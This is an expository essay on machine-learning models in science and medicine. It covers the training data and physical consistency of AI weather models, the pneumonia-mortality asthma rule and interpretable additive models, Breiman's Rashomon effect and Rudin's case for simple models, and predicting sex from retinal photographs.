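GraphCast's training data contain about 57,000 snapshots of the weather at six-hour intervals, and nobody measured most of the numbers in them. They come from ERA5, a record that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts produced by reanalysis. In reanalysis, a physical model makes a short forecast, and a computer adjusts it toward the available observations from satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations. The next forecast starts from the adjusted state. Where observations are missing, the record contains mostly what the physical model calculated.

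A network trained on ERA5 therefore learns partly from the atmosphere and partly from a physical model, including that model's mistakes. Lam and colleagues left rainfall out of their comparison because ERA5's rainfall figures have known biases. ERA5's figures for the strongest winds in tropical cyclones (such as hurricanes and typhoons) are also too low, as Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*.

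Each forecast also relies on physics, because its starting snapshot comes from a similar mixture of observations and physical modeling. Dan Brown, operations chief at the US National Hurricane Center, says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that physical models built the baseline from which the AI models learned. Learned models have replaced physical models in computing the step from one snapshot to the next, but they don't show that anyone could have forecast the weather this well without working out the physics.

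Learned weather forecasts also don't support the 2009 essay's case for memorization. Short phrases recur constantly, but the global weather never repeats closely enough for a forecast to copy what followed last time. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate that copying would require a record of 10³⁰ years. About 40 years is enough for neural networks because they learn a smooth rule for how the weather changes, and because what they learn from a storm in one region can apply to similar storms in another.

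### The record since 2025

The European centre has run a learned ensemble, AIFS-ENS, as part of its regular service since July 2025. An ensemble is a set of forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, explain that the network produces different forecasts from the same starting point by adding different random noise to its internal numbers. Its training uses a loss function based on the continuous ranked probability score, for which lower is better:

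score = average distance from the forecasts to the outcome − half the average distance between forecasts

In the wind example, the pair of forecasts 10 and 14 scores 2 − 1 = 1 whichever wind occurs (the second average includes each forecast's zero distance to itself), while two forecasts of 12 score 2 − 0 = 2. Training to lower this score therefore favors distinct possibilities over a blurred average.

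When the European centre introduced the ensemble, it reported that the ensemble beat physical models on many measures, by up to 20%. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry suggests that the European centre's and Google DeepMind's AI weather models have proven the most accurate so far.

DeepMind published its cyclone model in *Nature* in August 2026. The model learned from nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and a database of almost 5,000 past storms, according to ETV Bharat's *How Google DeepMind's Open-Source WeatherNext AI Gives Forecasters An Extra Day* (2026). Its three-day forecasts are on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The accuracy surprised researchers because the model's grid points are 28 km apart, much too far to show the core of a hurricane in detail.

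In 2025, its first season at the National Hurricane Center, the model predicted the positions of 13 Atlantic storms five days ahead with an average error of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main US physical model. These preliminary figures, from Jacobs (2025), *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*, leave out the European physical model, traditionally a stronger competitor. The center's official forecasts, which experts prepare using several models, are a better comparison. AI models beat the official track forecasts at nearly every lead time that season, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

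The pattern continued in 2026. Through September 6, DeepMind's track forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than the official ones at five days, but its forecasts of storm strength only matched them, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The official forecasters consult DeepMind's model before issuing their own forecasts, so the tie on strength could partly reflect their use of its predictions.

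A storm's strength is also harder to predict than its path. The path depends on large-scale winds, which are common in the training data, while strength depends on small-scale processes near the storm's center. Chalumeau and colleagues compared FGN, a DeepMind weather model that uses the same method as the cyclone model, with the European centre's physical ensemble on 41 storms from 2025. FGN gave a higher probability than the ensemble to the actual positions of about 90% of the storms, but the peak winds it predicted were too weak. Further training on more recent weather analyses with stronger winds had not removed this bias, which resembles the one in ERA5. The cyclone model's database of past storms includes their observed strength, which may help the model avoid the same error.

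### Disturbances that never happened

A good forecast doesn't prove that a network has learned the laws of the atmosphere, any more than predicting a planet's position proves that it has learned Newton's law. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested Pangu-Weather, a learned model from the Chinese company Huawei, on situations unlike any in its training data. They started from the average weather of a season, which is smoother than the weather on any real day, and kept it constant by subtracting the change that the network would otherwise have made:

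new state = *N*(state) − [*N*(average) − average]

*N* is the network. If the state is exactly average, the new state is average too, so any change must come from a disturbance that the researchers add. The effects of a local disturbance spread outward at realistic speeds. The researchers had expected them to reach the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training ruled this out.

The hardest test started with a region of low pressure over the North Pacific with no wind around it. Air should first rush toward the low, and then the Earth's rotation should gradually turn it until it circles the low. In the network's forecast, air flowed inward at about 5 meters per second after one hour. After three hours the wind had reached 10 meters per second and turned clockwise, and after six it blew almost parallel to the lines of equal pressure. The timing is about right for that latitude, where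 the Earth's rotation turns a freely swinging pendulum by 90 degrees in about nine hours.

Hakim and Masanam also placed weak lows in the tropical Atlantic in late summer. Lows less than about 5 hectopascals (hPa) deep did not intensify, while deeper ones quickly became hurricanes. (Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hPa.) When they removed all the moisture from the air, a storm that had developed in the earlier test died out. Real hurricanes get their energy from condensing water vapor, but Pangu-Weather has no equation for condensation. In the other two tests, steady heating over the tropics produced waves that spread to higher latitudes, and a disturbance in the winter jet stream produced realistic storms.

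These results make it hard to argue that the network merely replays past weather. But Hakim and Masanam chose the tests themselves, judged the results mostly by whether they looked right, and didn't run the same experiments on a physical model.

### Errors that fail to grow

Selz and Craig compared Pangu-Weather with a physical model and found that it did not reproduce the butterfly effect, in which tiny errors grow so fast that they limit how far ahead anyone can forecast. Such errors begin in thunderstorms, double many times within hours and spread until they affect weather across the planet.

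They made five forecasts from starting points on June 26, 2021 that differed by a thousandth of the uncertainty in real starting estimates. They measured how far the forecasts diverged by the variance between them in the wind at an altitude of about 9 km. In ICON, the variance rose sharply within hours. In Pangu-Weather, it was only 3.1 times its initial value after three days, about 100,000 times smaller than in ICON.

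If errors always grew at the same rate, each halving of the initial error would extend the forecast by the same amount of time, and there would be no limit to how far ahead people could predict. Errors in Pangu-Weather grow this way. In ICON, smaller errors grow faster, so each halving extends the forecast by less than the one before.

In 2026, Selz and Craig published a follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, which found that none of six AI models reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. In ICON, early errors grow where it rains, but this link was missing in every AI model. GraphCast and three others showed some fast error growth, but its source was numerical noise, probably rounding errors on graphics chips. In two of these four models, the fast growth disappeared when the researchers ran them on ordinary processors. One of the two,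 NeuralGCM, computes large-scale winds with physical equations and uses a network only for the rest. In ICON, the limit of predictability was 12 to 13 days by the measure Selz and Craig chose.

The missing effect probably does little harm to everyday forecasts. The starting errors in those forecasts are a thousand times larger than those in the test, and the AI models represent the growth of such large errors fairly well. Selz and Craig attribute the missing effect to the training data. The errors in ERA5 are much larger than the tiny differences they introduced, so a network can't learn from ERA5 how tiny errors grow.

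Hassanzadeh and colleagues also blame the data, but because the snapshots leave out small, fast processes. They tested this on an artificial system with 8 slow variables representing large weather patterns and 256 fast ones representing processes such as thunderstorms. Networks trained only on widely spaced values of the slow variables forecast those variables well but showed no butterfly effect. Those trained on every variable at every time step showed rapid error growth, and their forecasts were about seven times worse. The artificial data contained no measurement errors, so the butterfly effect can disappear without them.

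The published versions of Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps showed fast error growth, and its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that learned models forecast well partly because they capture the average effect of small processes without the errors those processes amplify. The Pangu-Weather result alone is weak evidence for this, because the one-hour version runs 24 times as often and has more chances to accumulate ordinary mistakes. The artificial system is stronger evidence, because the researchers could add the fast variables without changing the time step.

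Researchers also trained networks to predict earlier weather from later weather. Solving the physical equations backward fails quickly, because friction and mixing erase information about the past, and small errors grow rapidly when a computer tries to recover it. Yet a network trained on ERA5 predicted weather up to 6.5 days back with useful accuracy, compared with 9.1 days forward. These networks have learned an atmosphere that is smoother and closer to reversible than the real one.

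Newer ensembles do better on some of these tests. Chen and colleagues found that errors spread to larger scales in all four learned ensembles they examined, including AIFS-ENS. AIFS-ENS also had realistic amounts of wind energy at each scale, but it didn't transfer energy from small scales to large ones as a physical model does. Chen and colleagues used the same starting date as Selz and Craig, so their results, like the 2023 and 2026 comparisons with ICON, depend heavily on the weather of one week in June 2021.

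### Storms stronger than any in training

A hurricane stronger than any on record matters a great deal in practice. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) simulated one by hiding strong storms from a model called FourCastNet. For one training set, they removed every snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, about a quarter of the data. This roughly eliminated cyclones of Category 3 and above. For a second set, used as a control, they removed the same number of snapshots at random but kept the strong storms. A third set left out strong storms only in the North Atlantic, and a fourth only in the western Pacific. They trained five networks on each of these sets and five on the full record.

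The test used all 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa. Networks trained on the full record or the control set forecast these storms fairly well, though they made them somewhat too weak. The network trained without strong storms forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started with a cyclone already stronger than any tropical storm in its training data, it predicted that the cyclone would weaken. It was about as accurate as the others on ordinary global weather, so the usual tests would not have revealed the problem.

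Removing strong storms from only one ocean did much less harm. Networks trained without strong western Pacific storms still predicted that such storms would intensify, and they matched the networks trained on all the data for 3 of the 13 storms tested there. Training on winter storms outside the tropics didn't help the networks predict strong hurricanes, although many of those storms had equally low pressure. Winter storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas hurricanes depend on condensing water vapor. FourCastNet could generalize from strong hurricanes in one ocean to those in another, but not from weak hurricanes to strong ones.

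Sun and colleagues also checked a law that relates the wind in a cyclone to its pressure. Above the layer of air near the ground, the force that pulls air toward the center approximately balances the effects of circling the center and of the Earth's rotation:

*g* × slope = *V*²/*r* + *f* × *V*

*V* is the wind speed, *r* the distance from the center, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *f* a number that depends on latitude. The slope is how steeply a surface of equal pressure rises away from the center. At 20 degrees north, a wind of 50 meters per second at a distance of 50 km requires a slope of (0.05 + 0.0025)/9.81, or about 5 meters per kilometer. Storms in ERA5 satisfy this law, as expected, since ERA5 was built with a physical model. FourCastNet's forecasts violated it within about 200 km of the center even when the training data included strong storms, so the violation can't by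 itself explain why the other networks failed on Category 5 storms.

Sun and colleagues studied only one model because training takes so much computation, and newer models may do better. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN produced a realistic relation between a storm's strongest wind and its lowest pressure, once they corrected for its winds being too weak. FGN's training scored each variable and place separately, so it didn't directly reward getting this relation right. This is good evidence that a network can learn a physical relation without being given it. But the test is looser than checking the balance of forces throughout a storm, and FGN's training data included strong cyclones.

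### A better forecast without an explanation

An extra day of accuracy helps people decide whether to evacuate a town. Learned models also need so little computation that DeepMind's system can generate 1,000 possible scenarios for each storm. KJZZ reports that in October 2026, the system predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models initially pointed toward Louisiana.

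The forecasters who rely on the model still can't say why it was right. "It makes us a little uncomfortable," Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told KJZZ. An explanation would be most useful for an unusual storm, when the model's past record is a poor guide to how it will perform. The laws of motion still apply to a storm stronger than any before it, even if the simplified formulas in a physical model may not. FourCastNet predicted a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5 and gave no sign that anything was wrong. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physical models overall but did worse on rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

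The Hurricane Center's forecasters deal with this by blending learned and physical models. The two kinds make different errors, so forecasters can treat a large disagreement between them as a reason for caution. Brown says individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions from one run to the next, so forecasters still have to judge which ones best capture a given storm.

Scientists who want to understand the atmosphere have a harder problem, because they often need answers that can't be checked against past forecasts. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a learned model to search for small changes that would have turned Hurricane Fiona of 2022, which moved north over the Atlantic, into a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. They found a storm whose central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Such a search could help planners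 prepare for disasters that haven't happened. But Selz and Craig's comparison shows that learned and physical models can forecast equally well and still imply different things about how the atmosphere works, so planners would want to run the same storm through a physical model before building sea walls to protect against it.

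## Predicting pneumonia deaths: accuracy against interpretability

In the 1990s, a group based in Pittsburgh trained several kinds of model to help doctors decide whether to send pneumonia patients home. Its most accurate models were neural networks, but the group decided not to use them on patients because nobody could tell what they had learned. A wrong prediction may lead to a patient's death, and doctors have no equations to fall back on, whereas weather forecasters can run a learned model alongside a physical one and see within days which was closer. People still cite the case when they argue about whether accurate models have to be hard to understand.

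### Eight ways to predict the same deaths

Treating a pneumonia patient in hospital cost about 18 to 28 times as much as treating one at home. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) wanted a model to identify patients whom doctors could safely send home. Ideally, it would need only a few facts about each patient and be simple enough for a doctor to work out on paper.

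The group had the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals with pneumonia. About 11% of the patients died in hospital. The researchers trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Clinical experts cut the more than 250 items in each record down to 46 they thought relevant, such as age, blood pressure and a history of asthma. They also divided measurements into medically meaningful ranges, so the data already reflected a good deal of medical theory before training began.

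Overall accuracy was a poor guide to how well a program identified low-risk patients. Ambrosino and colleagues trained a program that learns if-then rules, such as "if the patient is under 23 and has enough oxygen in the blood, predict low risk". When a missed death and a false alarm counted equally, the rules were correct for 90% of the test patients, but only because they classified nearly everyone as low risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. When a missed death counted 30 times as much as a false alarm, the rules classified 35% of patients as low risk, and 15 of those 1,521 died. This met the doctors' target of a 1% death rate, although overall accuracy fell to 45%.

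Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight models on the same records. They used each model to pick out the safest 10% of patients, then the safest 20%, and so on up to 60%, and counted how many of those patients had died. At every level, the death rates for all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. The neural network had about 600 parameters, while one version of logistic regression had ten. The researchers estimated that it would take between 27,000 and 2.6 million test patients to tell standard logistic regression apart from the other models. More training data probably wouldn't have helped, since the network's errors stopped falling noticeably after about 3,000 cases.

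The network did better by another measure, the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the project's best networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these records. This is compatible with the 1997 result, which did not measure how the models ranked the sicker patients. On the project's other dataset, the gap was much wider, 0.86 against 0.77.

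That other dataset had 2,287 patients, some treated in hospital and some at home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used it to predict deaths, severe complications and emergency admissions to intensive care. The best of its 11 models was a network trained to predict several related outcomes at once. So the network's advantage ranged from negligible to large, depending on the data and the measure.

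### The asthma rule

One rule the program learned was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule described the records correctly. Hospitals considered these patients such high risks that they usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML*, a set of lecture slides, that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

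The trouble is that the records and the decision concern different probabilities:

in the records: P(death | the patient's condition, the usual hospital care)
for the decision: P(death | the patient's condition, sent home)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of asthmatic patients would die if sent home but only 5% die in intensive care, compared with 11% of all hospital patients. A model trained on the hospital records would learn the 5% death rate and rank asthmatic patients among the safest to send home.

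The records covered only people in hospital, so Cooper and colleagues stated that they were assuming a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption fails for patients with asthma. Neither the 1995 paper nor the 1997 paper mentions the asthma rule, so the story comes from an account written roughly two decades later by Caruana, who had worked on the project, and his co-authors. They found the same pattern again in the same records.

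The researchers reasoned that if the rule learner had found this pattern, the network must have found it too. They could have checked by comparing the network's predictions for the same patient with and without asthma. They also knew several ways to fix the problem, such as retraining the network without the asthma variable. But they worried that the network might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody would think to check. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get unusually intensive care, and the network might then recommend sending them home. The group chose logistic regression instead. It had also associated asthma with lower risk, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it.

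Later work suggests that the worry was justified. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk by Caruana, the network had probably also learned that chest pain and heart disease lower the risk of death. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule learner had produced no such rules. Reading one model therefore can't show everything that another has learned from the same data.

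### A model made of curves

Logistic regression is easy to read because each variable contributes to a risk score in a straight line. Unless someone divides age into ranges, ten extra years add the same amount at 30 as at 80. A generalized additive model replaces each straight line with a curve of any shape:

score = baseline + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(temperature) + …
probability of death = 1/(1 + *e*^(−score))

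Caruana and colleagues used a version called GA2M, which also has terms for pairs of variables. Their training program built each curve out of many small decision trees. It fitted the single variables first, then searched for pairs that helped explain the remaining errors. For the pneumonia records, it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. The model therefore consists of 46 single-variable graphs and 10 heat maps, which a doctor can look at one at a time.

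A baseline score of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of death of about 10%. Being 86 years old adds 0.35 to the score, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. A patient with both, and average in everything else, has a score of −0.85 and a 30% risk of death. If the patient also has asthma, and the asthma term is −0.4 (an invented value), the score falls to −1.25 and the risk to 22%. Setting the asthma term to zero brings the risk back to 30%, and setting it to +0.4 raises the risk to 39%.

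Caruana and colleagues compared GA2M with other methods on the pneumonia records and on a much larger task, predicting which of about 100,000 patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Two of the other methods, random forests and LogitBoost (a form of boosting), were black boxes.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
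| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The comparison doesn't include the neural network from the 1990s. If that network really beat logistic regression by 0.02, it would have scored about 0.86, roughly the same as GA2M. Logistic regression was also at a disadvantage because it used the experts' ranges, which split age into ten groups. When Caruana and colleagues gave GA2M the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which is most of its lead. GA2M could find where risk starts to rise more accurately from the data than from the experts' ranges.

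The asthma term was easy to find because it had its own graph, which wrongly showed asthma lowering the risk of death. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed lower risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. The heart-rate graph was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the database stored all normal and missing heart rates as zero, leaving no patients in that range. Predicted risk also jumped at age 67, perhaps because recent retirees had different health insurance.

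An expert can remove the asthma term or redraw its graph, but a doctor has to decide how high the risk should be, because the records don't show what happens to asthmatic patients at home. The graphs for wheezing and chronic lung disease may also need correcting, since these conditions often accompany asthma and their terms may include some of the effect of intensive care. Retraining the model without the asthma variable could make this worse, because the terms for the remaining variables would then pick up some of the asthma term's effect.

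Whether the model needs repair depends on who is using it. Caruana (2022) points out that the original version is right for a health insurer, which wants to know how many patients will die under the care they actually receive.

The model for hospital readmission is harder to read. It has more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues explained it by showing, for each of three patients, the six terms that added most to the patient's risk. That may be enough for a doctor who wants to understand one prediction, but someone looking for another rule like the one about asthma would have to go through the graphs of all the terms.

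### Breiman's forests and his Rashomon effect

Breiman would not have expected GA2M to match the black boxes. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability, and had seen how easily people understood them. In the 1970s he showed a group of Colorado judges a tree that predicted delays in criminal trials. One branch separated District N, where trials took longer, from the other districts. As he left, he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet."

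For prediction, he gave trees only a B. Random forests got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. His evidence was a comparison of the two on ten datasets:

| Dataset | Errors, single tree | Errors, forest | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% | 51% |
| Radar signals (ionosphere) | 11.2% | 5.5% | 51% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% | 4% |
| Types of glass | 30.4% | 22.0% | 28% |
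| Soybean diseases | 8.6% | 5.7% | 34% |
| Printed letters | 12.4% | 3.4% | 73% |
| Satellite images | 14.8% | 8.6% | 42% |
| Space shuttle | 0.062% | 0.007% | 89% |
| DNA sequences | 6.2% | 3.9% | 37% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% | 64% |

Breiman called this conflict the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are better. He recommended aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works. The table supports him on most datasets, but the forest hardly improved accuracy on diabetes. Two people with identical test results can differ in whether they have diabetes, and no model can predict that difference from the results alone. This is rarely a problem with letters and digits, because a person can nearly always tell which one a picture shows.

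His other observation was that very different models often predict equally well. He named it the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses agree on the facts of a crime but tell different stories about it. Suppose that a statistician has 30 variables and wants the best equation that uses five of them. There are 142,506 ways to choose five, and usually many of the resulting equations have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three such equations as an illustration. Their variables are:

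- numbers 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27
- numbers 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22
- numbers 2, 7, 8, 11 and 28

Only variable 8 appears twice, with a weight of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in the other. A scientist who found any one of these equations might conclude that its five variables are the important ones. Breiman saw the same problem with trees, where removing 2% or 3% of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points, he got 32 distinct solutions with about equal error. Networks trained on the same arithmetic task can also learn different algorithms.

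The eight models in the pneumonia study predicted about equally well, but one used six variables and others used all 46. They also made different mistakes. Cooper and colleagues used five of the models to make separate lists of the 40% of patients at lowest predicted risk. Fifty-three patients on these lists died. Only 7 of them were on all five lists, while 21 were on just one. Two hospitals with equally accurate models could therefore send different patients home.

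### Why one of the good models may be simple

Breiman saw the Rashomon effect as a reason to distrust anyone who infers nature's mechanism from a single model. In 2019 Cynthia Rudin of Duke University urged developers to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable models instead. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, she argues that the Rashomon effect also undermines Breiman's Occam dilemma, because if a dataset has many different good models, some are probably simple.

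Her argument starts with noise, meaning that people with the same measurements can have different outcomes. Noise makes complicated models generalize poorly, so analysts switch to a simpler class of models, and a larger share of that class performs about equally well. If the set of good models is large, it contains neighborhoods in which a good model can change slightly in any direction and still be good. Simple functions can often closely approximate complicated ones, and when they do, a large enough neighborhood around a complicated model will contain a simple one that performs about as well.

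A small invented example shows why noise matters. Let *x* be a measurement between 0 and 1, and suppose that a patient's true probability of dying is

*p* = 0.10 + 0.20*x* + 0.04*x*²

The straight line 0.10 + 0.24*x* is never more than 0.01 away from this curve. Nobody can predict exactly who will die, so even the true curve has an average squared error of about 0.16. Using the line instead adds at most 0.01², or 0.0001, to that error. This is far inside Breiman's 1% margin, so the line counts as a good model. If the same curve described something without noise, such as the position of a machine part, the true curve would have no error and the line would be clearly worse.

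Rudin saw this in her own work. From 2007 she tried to predict fires and explosions under New York's manholes from noisy records, including some about cables laid in the 1880s. Complicated methods did no better than logistic regression. But the engineers could understand the logistic regression model, and their comments helped her team correct the data, which made the predictions more accurate.

Rudin also cites Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac and replied to Breiman in 2001. Hoadley found that every model with 27 to 36 variables performed equally well on his test data. A readable scorecard slightly beat a neural network with 2,000 parameters. Breiman answered that this was an exception, but she thinks it is the norm.

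The argument depends on what counts as simple. Rudin includes additive models and carefully optimized decision trees, and requires only that the model fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. Breiman compared forests with trees from his own program, CART, which builds a tree one question at a time without changing earlier questions. A better tree of the same size may exist, but computers of the 1980s could not have found it, so his table is weaker evidence about trees in general. But a proof that a good simple model probably exists doesn't guarantee that anyone will find it, and the model for hospital readmissions has 4,000 terms, too many to fit on a sheet of paper.

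Rudin accepts that neural networks are far better for images and language, and says this is because these problems have no noise, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair. That explanation works for pictures, but not for language models. Most of Chinchilla's loss comes from the unpredictability of the next word. Language is very noisy by that standard, yet nobody has found a simple model that predicts text nearly as well as a large network. The other assumption, that a simple function can come close to the complicated one, fails for language. Noise makes small differences between models unimportant, but it doesn't make a simple model adequate when all simple models are far from the truth.

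Within medicine, the second pneumonia dataset is the difficult case for Rudin. Deaths and complications are noisy outcomes, but the network beat logistic regression by 0.09. She could reply that logistic regression is too simple and that an additive model might have closed the gap. Caruana and colleagues tested their additive model only on the first dataset, where the gap was already small.

### Recent comparisons

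In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, counting four methods twice because they can predict both numbers and categories. They didn't test forests, boosted black boxes or ordinary neural networks, so the study can't show how much accuracy, if any, people give up by choosing an interpretable model. However, they cite a 2025 comparison, mainly of additive models, as strong evidence against a tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability.

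Their results still bear on Rudin's point about what counts as simple. When the task was to predict a number, Explainable Boosting Machines, which are close relatives of GA2M, ranked first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did about as well, and linear models were near the bottom. Anyone who judges all interpretable models by linear regression will overestimate the loss of accuracy from using one. When the task was to choose between two categories, as in predicting death or survival, Explainable Boosting Machines had only a slight lead, and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart.

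Even within this group, simpler models were less accurate or took longer to train. Adding squares and products of variables to a linear model made it more accurate but gave it many more terms to read. Optimized trees of the kind Rudin recommends were much smaller than ordinary ones and almost as accurate, but took about 100 times as long to train.

A newer kind of black box also challenges Rudin's view that large networks have little to offer on noisy tables of data. A tabular foundation model such as TabPFN trains in advance on millions of artificial datasets, and can then make predictions from a new table, such as a hospital's records, without further training. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, report that a recent version matches combinations of models that take four hours to tune. Those combinations are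 also mostly black boxes, so this doesn't show that the network would beat a good additive model on noisy medical records.

Researchers have started to make these models more readable. One called GAMformer produces the curves of an additive model directly. Miftachov and colleagues changed the last step of another so that each prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes:

predicted risk = *w*₁*y*₁ + *w*₂*y*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*y*ₙ

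Here *y* is 1 for a past patient who died and 0 for one who survived, and the weights add up to 1. If three past patients have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and only the first died, the predicted risk is 50%. On 55 datasets, the modified model predicted about as well as existing tabular foundation models.

A doctor could look up those three patients and might notice that the survivors had asthma and went to intensive care. But a large network still determines which past patients count as similar, and nobody can tell how. The weights may also be spread over hundreds of patients, too many to look up. Miftachov and colleagues let users concentrate the weights on fewer patients, which they describe as a tradeoff between accuracy and how easily people can inspect a prediction.

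### Explaining a model afterwards

Developers can keep a black-box model instead of building a readable one, and add a post-hoc explanation, a separate description of why the model gave an output. Breiman's scrambling test on the hepatitis records is an example. Popular methods such as LIME and SHAP estimate how much each variable contributed to a particular prediction.

GA2M's graphs are the model itself, so adding up their values gives exactly the prediction that the doctor sees. A post-hoc explanation, by contrast, is usually an approximation and can leave out what matters. For example, asthma might lower a network's predicted risk by 10 points for patients under 50 and raise it by 10 points for older ones. If the two groups are equally large, a summary of average effects will show that asthma makes no difference. Explanations of individual predictions would reveal the problem only to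 someone who looked at patients from both age groups.

Post-hoc explanations can still be useful for images and text, where no readable model is nearly as accurate as a neural network. The options there are to explain the network's outputs afterwards, study its internal workings, or not use it. For a table of 46 medical variables, a hospital can usually try an additive model first and see how much accuracy it would lose.

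### Does a readable model reveal causes?

GA2M's graphs show exactly how asthma affects the model's prediction, but Caruana and colleagues warn readers not to interpret the graphs as showing causal effects on patients. Adding or removing a variable and retraining the model would change the other graphs, even though the disease itself would be the same.

Rudin also treats the two questions separately. Past crimes help to predict whether someone will commit another, but they don't cause it, so a readable model of reoffending can be useful without describing any causes. To estimate a factor's effect, she prefers to match people who are nearly identical except for that factor and compare their outcomes. Here, a researcher would look for pairs of similar asthmatic patients, one treated in hospital and one at home. Everyone in the main pneumonia dataset was in hospital, so it contains no such pairs,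 and neither more records of the same kind nor a more readable model would help.

The second dataset did include people treated at home, but doctors had chosen whom to send there, presumably the healthier ones. Assigning patients to home or hospital at random would remove that difference, but Cooper and colleagues ruled it out as unethical because some very sick people would end up at home. They suggested instead giving the model to a random half of the doctors and checking whether those doctors sent more patients home without more deaths or serious illness. Such a trial could test even a black box, but if the model still contained the asthma rule, the researchers might learn of it only from what happened to the patients.

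## Reading a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina

Each of the 46 variables in the pneumonia records had a name, so a doctor could recognize the asthma rule as dangerous. A network receives a photograph as hundreds of thousands of brightness values, none of which means much alone. In 2017 a group at Google reported that networks could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Eye doctors couldn't do this, and nobody had told the networks what to look for. Researchers have been trying to identify the cue ever since.

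### A prediction that doctors could not make

A retinal photograph shows the optic disc, a bright spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the blood vessels that branch out from it. The macula, a darker area to one side of the disc, provides sharp central vision. The fovea is at the center of the macula.

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on about 1.8 million retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. Most of the patients came from EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease, and the rest from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They used Inception-v3, a convolutional network with 22 million parameters, and averaged the predictions of ten trained copies.

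On new patients, the AUC for sex was 0.97, so given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, the network would correctly tell which was which 97% of the time. Its age predictions were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years from always guessing the average age. For smoking, the AUC was only 0.71.

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues later gave 26 ophthalmologists pairs of photographs and asked which showed a man's eye. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time, no better than chance.

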